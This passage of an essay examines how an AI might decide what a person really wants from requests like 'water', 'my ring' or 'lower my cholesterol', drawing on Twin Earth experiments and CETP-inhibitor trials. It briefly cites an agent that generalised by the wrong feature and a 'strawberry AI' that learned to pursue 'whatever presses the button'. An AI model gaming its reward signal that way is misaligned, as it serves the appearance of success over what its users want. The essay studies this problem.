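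Even an AI that never makes this mistake has to settle width, meaning which aspect of the object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, in an experiment where location couldn't help it. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour and not by shape. Both were real objects in the maze, and the agent could choose either without fooling anyone.

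The same question applies to strawberries. The AI might find a frozen one, a white variety, or one bred to look perfect and taste of nothing. All of them grew on strawberry plants, and the AI could bring any of them without deceiving anyone. A person decorating a cake would rank them differently from a person who wants seeds to plant, but the instruction "fetch the strawberry, not the approval" doesn't reflect that difference.

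## Water: the substance or its familiar properties

Water raises the same problem of width as the coloured shapes in the maze. The stuff in a glass is H2O, and it is also clear, drinkable and quenches thirst. On Earth, being H2O and having these familiar properties nearly always go together, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a liquid with the same familiar properties is not H2O.

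Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst equally well. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of either liquid, a person on each planet points at a lake and says "water". The two people match in every thought and sensation. Putnam held that the word refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the liquid the speaker's community has been calling "water". So on Earth it refers to H2O, and on Twin Earth to XYZ. Nothing in the speakers' heads differs, so what is in their heads can't settle what the word refers to.

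Philosophers call this view externalism. It allows facts that a competent speaker may not know to help determine what her word refers to, as Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*. Many philosophers treat Putnam and Saul Kripke as holding a single view of natural kind terms, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger", but Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism, the doctrine that a kind has properties it could not lack. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without this doctrine, externalism can't support Putnam's own claim that XYZ isn't water.

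### Does the thirsty traveller get what she wanted?

Suppose the verdict is correct and "water" refers to H2O. A thirsty traveller from Earth lands on Twin Earth and asks her AI for water. The AI has analysed the lake and found that it contains no H2O. If her desire is for whatever the word "water" refers to, she could drink from the lake, stop being thirsty, and still not have what she wanted.

This odd result comes from confusing what her word refers to with what she cares about in the thing. Either can change while the other stays the same. A chemist travelling with her also uses "water" for H2O, but needs it for an experiment that depends on its molecules. XYZ would ruin the experiment, though the thirsty traveller could happily drink it. A thirsty native of Twin Earth uses "water" for XYZ, yet the native and the traveller would each be content with the other's drink.

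The honey calculation assumed that a state's value depends only on whether it counts as honey. For water, let $w(m)$ be 1 if the liquid in state $m$ is what "water" refers to, and 0 if it isn't. Let $q(m)$ be 1 if the liquid safely relieves thirst, and 0 if it doesn't. If success is worth 10 to each traveller, then

$$u_{\text{thirsty}}(m) = 10\,q(m), \qquad u_{\text{chemist}}(m) = 10\,w(m).$$

For XYZ, $w = 0$ and $q = 1$, so it is worth 10 to the thirsty traveller and nothing to the chemist. A proof that Putnam was right about the word "water" would establish the value of $w$, but the AI still wouldn't know which formula applies to the person it is dealing with.

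This also limits what Twin Earth can show against the conception reading. A speaker's way of thinking about water may settle what would satisfy her even if, as Putnam argues, it doesn't settle what her word refers to.

The thirsty traveller has a reason to care about chemistry. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* explains that because glasses of water share a chemical structure, we can expect a new one to dissolve sugar as earlier ones did. The same structure supports expectations she has never tested, such as how drinking the liquid for a month will affect her kidneys. Putnam could stipulate that XYZ is safe, but an AI would have to find out whether it is. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, looks like ordinary water. A glass of it is harmless, but animals that drink nothing else eventually die.

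Suppose relieving her thirst is worth 10, poisoning her is worth −1,000, and making her wait an hour for water from the ship is worth 0. If the AI is 98% confident that XYZ is safe, serving it has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so she should wait. At 99.9% confidence, the expected value is 8.99, so the AI should serve it. The AI can use the chemistry as evidence about safety without deciding that she wanted H2O for its own sake.

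If an AI refuses to serve her safe XYZ because of its composition, she stays thirsty only because of how "water" is defined. But it would also be wrong to interpret "water" as "whatever relieves thirst", since a slice of melon or a saline drip would then count. She asked for something to drink that is like what she drinks at home. The AI can tell her that the lake holds a different liquid that tastes the same and that tests show is safe, and then let her decide.

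### People who say it both is and isn't water

Many philosophers assumed that ordinary people would agree with Putnam about XYZ. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) tested this in *Water is and is not H2O* with stories about water, gold and tigers. To avoid choosing wording that suited their hypothesis, they borrowed the main stories from another researcher, who had written them for a different purpose.

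In their first experiment, they recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some participants read about a liquid that matched water in every observable way but had a different chemical make-up. They could say that it was water, that it was not water, or that both were true in a sense. The third option began "There's a sense in which the liquid from Twin Earth is water" and went on to say that, on reflection about what being water really means, there is also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all".

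For water, 54% chose the two-sense option, 25% said the liquid wasn't water and 21% said it was. The figures for gold were 68%, 26% and 6%, and for tigers 42%, 37% and 21%. Other participants read about a liquid that differed from water in appearance as well as make-up, and 81% of them said it simply wasn't water. So people weren't choosing the two-sense option just because it was offered.

The option joins two claims, and someone might choose it while believing only one. In a second experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate each claim separately, from 1 for disagreement to 7 for agreement. When the thing looked the same, the claim that in a sense it belonged to the kind averaged 4.73, and the claim that in a sense it truly didn't averaged 4.39, both slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4. When it looked different, the averages were 2.92 and 5.48.

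Tobia and colleagues take this as evidence that people have two standards for being water, one based on appearance and use and the other on hidden structure. They also discuss a rival explanation, that people use a single standard and XYZ is a borderline case. Similarly, a man who is 5 feet 11 inches might be tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, though nobody thinks "tall" has two standards. They propose testing whether people would accept that statement about him, and they acknowledge that the moderate ratings are weaker evidence against the single-standard explanation than high ratings would have been.

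Context affected which standard people used. The researchers asked 456 people how strongly they agreed that the liquid was water, the metal was gold or the animal was a tiger. In one version, a university rule required instructors to give chemistry students a sample of water, and an instructor gave them the liquid from Twin Earth. In another, a town required residents to get approval before making a pool of water in their yards, and someone filled a pool with the liquid. People agreed more strongly that the liquid was water under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was reliable but small. Context accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

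A more realistic story produced the same pattern. In it, a laboratory modified the genes of salmon so that they grew all year round but looked and tasted the same. Participants were more willing to call the fish salmon when the question was whether a local salmon tax applied than when it was whether students had received a proper salmon sample. This held for both 150 people recruited online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

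Tobia and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes what the word means or only which of its meanings people think about. A simpler possibility is that people were asking what each rule was for. A town that regulates garden pools is presumably worried about drowning, and people can drown in XYZ too. An AI that receives a request for water can likewise use the setting as evidence of what the person needs the water for.

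People may have accepted the liquid as water partly because the stories described the difference in make-up as "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". A real person whose AI offers an unfamiliar liquid has no such guarantee, so may care more about the chemistry.

### Experiments that favour the hidden structure

Other experiments differ on how much appearance counts. *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) describes three experiments in which people gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more they counted it as belonging to the kind. This fits a single sliding scale at least as well as two separate standards. If desires work the same way, an AI may do better to ask how good a substitute XYZ is for water than whether it is water.

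Two of the same researchers later tested the two-standards view directly. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues (2023) gave 600 people stories about samples that looked just like a familiar kind but had a different hidden structure. They used three types of question to test whether people counted the samples as members of the kind. The answers fit the view that only hidden structure matters, not the two-standards view. But these answers don't rule out a standard that requires both the right structure and the right appearance, because it would exclude the same samples. To distinguish these views, researchers would also need samples with the right structure and the wrong appearance, like the tasteless honey.

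The strongest quantitative evidence that "water" refers to a substance with a particular hidden structure comes from *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann 2022). In its story, a group from Earth arrives on Twin Earth in 1750, and one of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. About 85% of participants judged her statement false, although nobody in the story could have known this. A second experiment, about salt, gave a similar result.

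Koch and Wiegmann were mainly interested in what the word refers to later. On Kripke's account, a word keeps its reference as long as it was properly introduced and nobody intends to use it differently. On the causal source view, proposed by Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt, a word refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it, so its reference can drift when speakers spend years dealing with something new. To compare the two accounts, Koch and Wiegmann moved the story forward 40 years. In one version the settlers had used the Twin Earth substance every day, and in the other they had slept the whole time. Each experiment had 200 participants.

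| Story | Statement true on arrival | True 40 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Water, settlers asleep | 13% | 11% |
| Water, settlers using it daily | 16% | 40% |
| Salt, settlers asleep | 12% | 16% |
| Salt, settlers using it daily | 19% | 53% |

Daily use changed many people's answers, which supports the causal source view over Kripke's. Many others still called the statement false, so Koch and Wiegmann repeated the salt story and asked those who saw no change whether the statement would eventually become true. Of these, 28% said it would. The researchers then counted 61% of answers as fitting the causal source view, a majority they describe as narrow, and 39% as fitting Kripke's.

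These results would be very strange if they applied directly to desire. Mary's first drink on Twin Earth would not give her what she wanted, but the same drink decades later would, even though her thirst, the liquid and her beliefs about its nature had all stayed the same. Reference may well change in this way, but it is hard to believe that what a thirsty person wants changes with it.

Participants' answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked what Mary referred to by "water" on arrival, about half chose an answer that included XYZ. Between 26% and 39% chose such an answer and also called her statement false. Koch and Wiegmann suggest that these people were describing what Mary meant to refer to, the liquid in front of her. An AI fetching her a drink needs to know what she meant more than whether her sentence was true.

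About 85% of Koch and Wiegmann's participants called Mary's statement false, whereas only 25% of Tobia and colleagues' participants chose "not water". Koch and Wiegmann's method may help explain the difference. They offered only "true" and "false", so anyone who thought the liquid was water in only one sense had to choose between them. They also trained participants beforehand. In one exercise, a shopper sincerely says that tomatoes are on special offer, unaware that the offer has just ended, and participants had to answer that her statement was false. About a quarter never passed the training and didn't go on to the experiment. Koch and Wiegmann think the training removed misunderstandings that had distorted earlier studies. But it also drew attention to hidden facts that make a sincere speaker wrong, which may have encouraged participants to treat XYZ as another such fact.

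The wording of a two-sense option also matters. In an experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reports that only 17% did. Between 42% and 68% chose Tobia and colleagues' longer option, which invited people to think about what it really means to be water.

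Devitt and Porter object to the idea that "water" has two meanings, because ordinary ambiguous words have two regular uses and most people have apparently never noticed a second meaning of "water". Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend the idea in *Ambiguous Reference* and argue that the meaning shifts with the conversation. But they accept that it is often unclear which meaning a speaker intends, because in ordinary cases the difference doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true whether "water" means H2O or the familiar clear liquid. A person who says this may have no settled view for the AI to discover, like the buyer who has never imagined honey without its taste.

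Devitt and Porter expected a better method to vindicate Kripke and Putnam. They told people about the "catoblepas", a beast with scales and poisonous breath that medieval scholars described after misobserving wildebeests, and had them write their own statements using the word. The results still showed that both description and causal history influenced how people used it. Participants also contradicted one another and themselves. Devitt and Porter blame unfamiliar words and fantastical stories, including those in their own experiments. They conclude that no single theory fits every word for a kind of thing. An AI should therefore not assume that the right reading of "water" will also be right for "salmon" or "gold".

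### Tea, sea water and chemists

Examples with real liquids avoid the problem of fantastical stories, and they also show that H2O content alone doesn't determine what people call water. In a study by the psychologist Barbara Malt (1994), participants estimated that tea was 91% H2O and salt water 83%, yet people call only salt water a kind of water. An AI that identified water by its H2O content would pick the tea first. Some philosophers reply that tea may still be water, and that we call it "tea" because a more specific name is available and the additions matter to us. Either way, a thirsty person is much better off with the tea, even though people more readily call the salt water "water".

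Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated much of Malt's work in Italy and compared chemists with laypeople. Laypeople estimated that liquids such as river water and mineral water were 69% H2O on average, and that liquids not called water were 51%. Chemists estimated 96% and 68%. The true average for the liquids not called water was about 76%.

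The researchers then had other participants rate how typical each kind of water was and how central it was to human life. Typicality correlated strongly with centrality, at 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did not correlate significantly with estimated H2O content in either group. Malt had found such a correlation, though a weaker one than with centrality, so H2O content played even less of a role in the new study. For chemists, centrality alone explained 65% of the variation in typicality, and adding the H2O estimates raised this to 67%. Each group of raters had only 20 to 26 people, so small differences in these results are uncertain.

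Chemists differed more clearly from laypeople when the question was about composition. They were as willing as laypeople to call something like mineral water "a type of water", but more willing to add that it was "only partly water". They seem to use the everyday category along with the chemical one. An AI that learns its user is a chemist therefore can't conclude that every request for water is a request for H2O, since a chemist who asks for water at lunch probably wants the same thing as anyone else.

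Opinions about Twin Earth also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study in which Indian and Indonesian participants were less likely than Americans to judge a water-like substance by its chemical structure. More educated participants were more likely to judge it that way. An AI trained mostly on the writing of educated Americans could easily overestimate how many of its users judge such substances by their chemical structure.

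### A ring and its perfect copy

XYZ has water's appearance but not its structure. A person can also want one thing rather than another when the two have the same appearance and structure. Suppose someone has lost her wedding ring, and her AI can either search for it or have a machine make a copy that is identical down to the last atom. Most people would want their own ring back, even though no one could tell the two apart by examining them.

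Even young children have preferences like this. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, used a conjuring trick to convince children that a machine could copy objects. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of a favourite toy. In a second study, many valued an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but they did not prefer the original when an object was valuable for a different reason. The children cared about an object's past when it connected the object to themselves or to a particular person, and were not simply suspicious of copies.

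George Newman and Paul Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, studied why adults value originals. Their five experiments, which used imaginary duplicates of things such as paintings and furniture, supported two reasons: people value an original artwork as the result of a unique creative act, and they value the artist's physical contact with it. Both are facts about the past, so a duplicate can't acquire either by matching the original's structure.

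This makes "the deeper cause" ambiguous. For water it meant the molecules, but for the ring it has to include an origin. The question is then one of distance as well as width, as it was when honey had to come from bees. Let $m$ be a complete physical description of a ring, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the histories of the original and the copy. The owner's preference is

$$u(m, h_1) > u(m, h_2).$$

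No function of $m$ alone can express this, because it would give both rings the same value. An AI could model every atom in the ring and still be unable to represent what the ring's owner wants. A finer model helps only if it includes the past, as the state in the honey calculation did by recording what the bees had done.

"My ring" works more like a name than like "water", because it picks out one particular object. But what a name refers to can change. Evans imagined two babies, Jack and John, who are accidentally switched, so that each grows up with the other's name. Suppose a jeweller switched two identical rings a week after the wedding, and the owner has worn the wrong one for 30 years. She now loses it, and the AI discovers that the original is still in the jeweller's safe. Evans thought that a name could lose its clear reference when people's information came from two sources. Her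 memories come from both rings, so "my ring" may not clearly refer to either. Even if it did, the AI wouldn't know which one she would rather have. She may want the ring from the ceremony, or the one she was wearing when her children were born, so the AI should tell her about the switch and ask.

An assistant would supply different things under the three readings. Suppose it has two liquids: XYZ, which it knows is safe, and H2O, which a harmless dye has turned brown and bitter. It also has the original ring and a perfect copy.

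| Who is asking | Deep-cause reading | Surface reading | Conception reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone thirsty | Brown H2O | XYZ | XYZ, if she is happy to drink it once she knows what it is |
| A chemist at work | Brown H2O, with the dye removed | XYZ | Brown H2O, with the dye removed |
| The ring's owner | The original if origin counts; either ring if only structure does | Either ring | The original |

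An assistant that follows the deep-cause reading gives the thirsty person an unpleasant drink, and one that follows the surface reading ruins the chemist's experiment. The conception reading works for all three people, but only if the assistant knows how each of them thinks about what they asked for. For example, a thirsty person who fears unfamiliar chemicals would rather have the brown water.

The assistant would probably learn of a mistake with the liquids, because the thirsty person would complain and the experiment would fail. But if it gives the ring's owner the copy, she will be as pleased as she would be with the original, and nothing she does afterwards will reveal the error. So the assistant has to keep track of which ring is which before it hands one over.

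## Cholesterol: one quantity people want lowered, several causes beneath it

A patient who asks an AI to help lower her cholesterol can't observe what she is asking about, much as the ring's owner couldn't tell her ring from the copy. She has a total cholesterol number from a blood test and a doctor's warning that it is too high.

Cholesterol is a single kind of molecule, and the total measures how much of it is in her blood. An AI that looked for a hidden chemical structure, as with water, would therefore arrive at the total. The finer model divides cholesterol by the particles that carry it, a distinction she doesn't make when she says "lower my cholesterol". People with a lot of it in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with a lot of it in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer, so many people call the first "bad cholesterol" and the second "good cholesterol".

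### Two diets with the same total

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use cholesterol to show how an instruction can specify a target without specifying what to do. Manipulating a variable is ambiguous when its value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that have the causal effects. A person with high LDL and low HDL can have the same total cholesterol as someone with low LDL and high HDL.

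In the invented population, LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. The chance of heart disease is 10% with low LDL and high HDL, and 80% with high LDL and low HDL. An instruction to bring a woman's total to medium could produce either mixture. Since the average chance in this population is about 48%, following the instruction could help or harm her. Looking at people who already have a medium total doesn't resolve this. About 61% of them have heart disease, because most have high LDL and low HDL, but neither mixture carries a 61% risk.

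Let $a$ be a treatment, $l$ and $h$ the levels of LDL and HDL that it leads to, and $E$ the event that the patient gets heart disease. If the treatment affects her heart only through those two levels, then

$$P(E \mid a) = \sum_{l,h} P(E \mid l,h)\,P(l,h \mid a).$$

We can use the treatment's effect on the total to rule out some pairs of $l$ and $h$, but not to work out how likely the remaining pairs are.

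Suppose a patient's LDL is 160 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), her HDL is 50, and other particles carry another 30, so her total is 240. Let her ten-year risk of heart disease, as a percentage, be

$$R = 10 + 0.1\,(l - 160) - 0.2\,(h - 50).$$

The coefficients are invented, and they assume that HDL protects the heart. Two diets would each bring her total down to 200.

| | LDL | HDL | Other | Total | Ten-year risk |
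|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 160 | 50 | 30 | 240 | 10% |
| Diet A | 120 | 50 | 30 | 200 | 6% |
| Diet B | 150 | 20 | 30 | 200 | 15% |

An AI that aimed only to lower total cholesterol would have no reason to prefer one diet to the other. A clinical trial might not reveal the problem either. If researchers tested only Diet A, they would report that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the results would show that they depended on how the total was lowered. When an AI doesn't know which mixture a treatment will produce, it can honestly give the full range of possible effects, weight them by probability, or say that it can't tell. Giving one figure as if it were the only one would be misleading.

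A coarse target isn't always ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that both mixtures with a medium total give the same 30% chance of heart disease. The total then determines the risk, and someone who cares only about heart disease can safely target the total. But they also imagine another disease that depends on HDL alone, and the total doesn't determine the risk of that disease. So whether a variable is too coarse depends on which of its effects the person cares about.

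### A drug that improved both numbers

If LDL harms and HDL protects, the natural remedy is to lower LDL and raise HDL instead of targeting total cholesterol. Pfizer developed a pill, torcetrapib, that did both. It blocks CETP (cholesteryl ester transfer protein), which moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and similar particles.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported the main trial, ILLUMINATE. This double-blind trial randomly assigned 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to take either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%.

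The patients taking torcetrapib nevertheless did worse. The researchers counted deaths from coronary heart disease, non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions for unstable angina as major cardiovascular events. The rate of these events was 25% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and the rate of death from any cause was 58% higher (14% to 119%). The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major event, compared with 5.0% of the other patients, and 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%.

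Researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years on average, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days. According to the Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006), a safety board reviewed the results on 1 December 2006 and found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group. Pfizer announced the next day that it would stop developing the drug.

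*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports that with torcetrapib, LDL fell from 80 to 58 mg/dL and HDL rose from 49 to 83, so their total rose from 129 to 141. An assistant that aimed only to lower this total would have had a reason to reject torcetrapib, though not a good one, while an assistant with the finer model would have recommended it.

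This re-targeting was done in good faith, on the best evidence available, and it harmed people. The harm doesn't show that HDL gives no protection, because torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The formula for $P(E \mid a)$ assumed that a treatment affects the heart only through LDL and HDL, which was not true of torcetrapib.

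Barter and colleagues couldn't tell whether these side effects or the blocking of CETP caused the harm. Blood pressure alone is an unlikely explanation, since patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%). Nurmohamed and colleagues blame a wider set of hormonal changes. They note that the drug had similar side effects in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't have produced them there. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) also treats the harm as specific to torcetrapib and identifies several blood proteins that may have contributed to it.

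*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review from 2014, argues that side effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would have had to cause the extra harm and also cancel the large benefit expected from the changes in HDL and LDL. The review's arithmetic is unreliable because it treats the 25% rise in cardiovascular events as a rise in deaths. The argument still has some force, but side effects would have had less benefit to cancel if the expected benefit from HDL was never real.

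### Does HDL protect anyone?

A second CETP drug, dalcetrapib, provided a cleaner test because it raised HDL while hardly changing LDL or blood pressure. Nurmohamed and colleagues summarise the large trials of all four drugs.

| Drug | Participants | HDL | LDL or apoB | Rate of major events compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | up 72% | LDL down 25% | 25% higher |
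| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | up 31–40% | almost no change | no clear difference |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | up about 95% | apoB down 16% | no clear difference |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | up about 138% | apoB 18% lower than control | 9% lower |

(The HDL figures for evacetrapib and anacetrapib come from earlier, smaller trials.)

ApoB is a protein found on LDL and several related particles. Each particle carries one molecule of it, so measuring apoB counts the particles. Dalcetrapib had no measurable benefit, and the benefit of anacetrapib was about what researchers would expect from its effect on LDL and similar particles. If HDL protected the heart, dalcetrapib should have helped and anacetrapib should have helped much more than it did. Nurmohamed and colleagues conclude that any benefit of these drugs comes from lowering LDL and apoB. Kastelein has an interest in this conclusion because he is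 chief scientific officer of a company developing another CETP drug on that basis, but the trial results support it fairly well. The evacetrapib results fit less well, though Nurmohamed and colleagues argue that the trial, which stopped after a median of 26 months, was too short to show the benefit.

The anacetrapib trial also shows how a measurement can mislead. LDL was 41% lower in the treated group than in the control group, according to the trial's routine test. When the researchers used a more exact method on 2,000 participants, the difference was 17%. An AI that trusted the routine test would have expected far too much benefit from the drug.

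Genetics provides evidence that doesn't depend on any drug. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that only raises HDL is like running a lifelong trial of slightly higher HDL. This method is called Mendelian randomisation. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) applied it to a variant of the LIPG gene that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had higher HDL but similar levels of other known risk factors. Given the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, their risk should have been 13% lower. In a comparison of 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who hadn't, carriers' odds of a heart attack were only 1% lower, with a confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

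Voight and colleagues also combined 14 genetic variants that affect only HDL. In observational data, an HDL increase of one standard deviation goes with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. When the same increase came from these variants, the odds were only 7% lower, and the estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with a substantial benefit or a moderate harm. For LDL, an increase of one standard deviation went with higher odds in both cases, 54% higher in observational data and 113% higher when the increase came from genes.

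This is good evidence that HDL, as doctors measure it, is largely a marker of low risk. Voight and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that some ways of raising HDL don't prevent heart attacks, and later work supports their caution. *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships between metabolic biomarkers* discusses an analysis in which HDL-raising variants of LIPG were associated with lower risk, while HDL-raising variants of two other genes were associated with higher risk. This may be because the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles matters less than how well the particles remove it from artery walls. If so, "raise HDL" is itself ambiguous, since different ways of raising it can affect risk differently.

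The example of the two diets also has to change. If HDL is only a marker, its coefficient in the formula should be zero. Diet B then lowers the patient's risk slightly, from 10% to 9%, instead of raising it to 15%. Diet A is still better, at 6%, but the large difference between the diets depended on a belief about HDL that was probably false.

### Where the target has moved since

Researchers still work on CETP drugs but now present them mainly as a way to lower LDL. In *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, Buzby (2025) reports a conference talk that recommended them for high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL goals. The newest drug, obicetrapib, lowers LDL by around 40%. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), has enrolled more than 9,500 patients in PREVAIL, a trial testing whether the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes.

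MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports that a European Medicines Agency committee has recommended obicetrapib, and that an independent board is expected to review PREVAIL's interim results in early 2027. NewAmsterdam cites a 21% reduction in cardiovascular events over one year in an earlier trial, but PREVAIL is the trial designed to test that effect.

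Even good genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a treatment will work. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle that also carries apoB, and genetic studies have long suggested that it causes heart disease. In Voight and colleagues' data, a variant that raises it was associated with a 72% higher risk of heart attack. In November 2026, researchers announced the results of the first large trial of a drug targeting it. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug, pelacarsen, lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% on average but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. The 8,323 participants already had cardiovascular disease, according to Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*.

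One trial doesn't prove that lipoprotein(a) is harmless. As Brody and colleagues explain, Mendelian randomisation estimates the effect of a lifelong difference, which may not match the effect of a change that starts late in life. A patient deciding whether to take a drug at 60 needs to know the effect of starting at 60.

Switching the target from total cholesterol to LDL was an improvement, and counting particles with apoB may be a further one. Switching to HDL was mostly a mistake. All of these measures are finer than total cholesterol, so an AI can't justify changing a patient's target just because the new one is more detailed. It needs evidence that changing the new variable, by the means it proposes, changes what happens to the patient.

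### What a word picks out after a split

Someone who asked to lower her cholesterol in 1960, before most people had heard of LDL, might have been asking for lower LDL without knowing it. The philosopher Hartry Field considered a similar question about physics in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newton treated mass as a single quantity, but in relativity his word could refer to either relativistic mass, which increases with an object's speed, or rest mass, which doesn't. His claim that momentum is mass times velocity is true only of relativistic mass, while his claim that an object's mass is the same however fast the observer is moving is true only of rest mass.

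Field saw no fact that could settle which of the two quantities Newton meant by "mass", so he proposed that the word partially denoted each. A sentence with the word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Much of what Newton wrote about mass therefore remains true without scientists having had to discover that he had been talking about one quantity all along.

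Total cholesterol is a real quantity that a laboratory can measure, whereas no single quantity has all the properties Newton attributed to mass. But total cholesterol doesn't have the steady effect on the heart that people attributed to it. When a patient says "cholesterol", the word might therefore partially denote both total cholesterol, which fits the chemistry, and LDL, which fits the danger people associate with the word.

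Applied to requests, Field's rule would count "lower my cholesterol" as fulfilled when it is fulfilled on every candidate for what "cholesterol" denotes. Diet B lowers the total, LDL and HDL, so it fulfils the request on any of these interpretations. But if HDL had been as protective as people once thought, the diet would also have raised the patient's risk by half. Fulfilling the request on every candidate protects her only if at least one of them is what she cares about.

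Jade shows how speakers can respond to a split. The word covers two minerals with different chemical compositions, nephrite and jadeite, which the French chemist Alexis Damour distinguished in the 1860s. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte treats jadeite as a real-life counterpart of the liquid on Twin Earth. On his account, Chinese speakers could tell that the new stone was different, and their earlier use of the word for jade left open whether it applied. They came to count the new stone as jade. LaPorte concludes that they made the word's meaning more precise rather than discovering what it had meant before.

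The philosopher Ian Hacking challenged this history in *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007). He attributed the shared name more to accidents of trade and taste than to a decision about a word. Some evidence from the period supports him. Chinese buyers had a separate name for the Burmese stone, *feicui*. In the 1790s the scholar Ji Yun recalled that people in his youth hadn't regarded it as jade, and he complained that it now cost far more than "true jade". He evidently still distinguished the two after buyers had stopped caring about the difference.

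LaPorte and Hacking disagree about how the word "jade" changed, but neither account supports an AI's claim to have found the one mineral everyone secretly wanted. A collector who asks for jade today may accept either mineral, or may want only the kind her grandmother wore. With cholesterol, speakers kept the word and added "good" and "bad". A patient who uses those labels has told the AI that she doesn't want all her cholesterol lowered, but one who has never heard them may not have a more precise wish for the AI to find.

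### A pigeon and the right level of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a test that an AI might use to decide how much detail a cause needs. In *Mental Causation* (1992), he imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked too. Being red is therefore a better candidate for the cause than being scarlet, because it includes only what made the difference. Being coloured would be too general, since the pigeon ignores blue triangles. Yablo calls a cause with the right amount of detail proportional to its effect.

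For cholesterol, the test helps rule out targets that are too general and targets that are too specific. Total cholesterol is too general, because two patients with a total of 200 can face very different risks. But if two treatments lower LDL in the same way and have no other relevant effects, the AI can ignore the difference between them, just as it can ignore the difference between scarlet and crimson. Even if the AI's model tracks every particle in the blood, the AI doesn't have to give the patient a separate target for each one.

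Proportionality also depends on which effect is being explained, as Spirtes and Scheines found with their second disease. Red is the right level of detail for explaining the pecking, but a printer matching the triangle's ink needs to know that it is scarlet. An AI therefore has to know which effect the patient cares about before it can use the test.

The test is less helpful when the coarse variable has no uniform effect, because it rules out total cholesterol without providing a replacement. The AI could construct one by grouping every combination of LDL, HDL, blood pressure and so on that leads to a low risk. This grouping would be perfectly proportional to heart disease, but only because the AI had defined it by the outcome, and it wouldn't help the patient work out what to change. The strawberry AI's concept of "whatever presses the button" fitted the labels perfectly for a similar reason.

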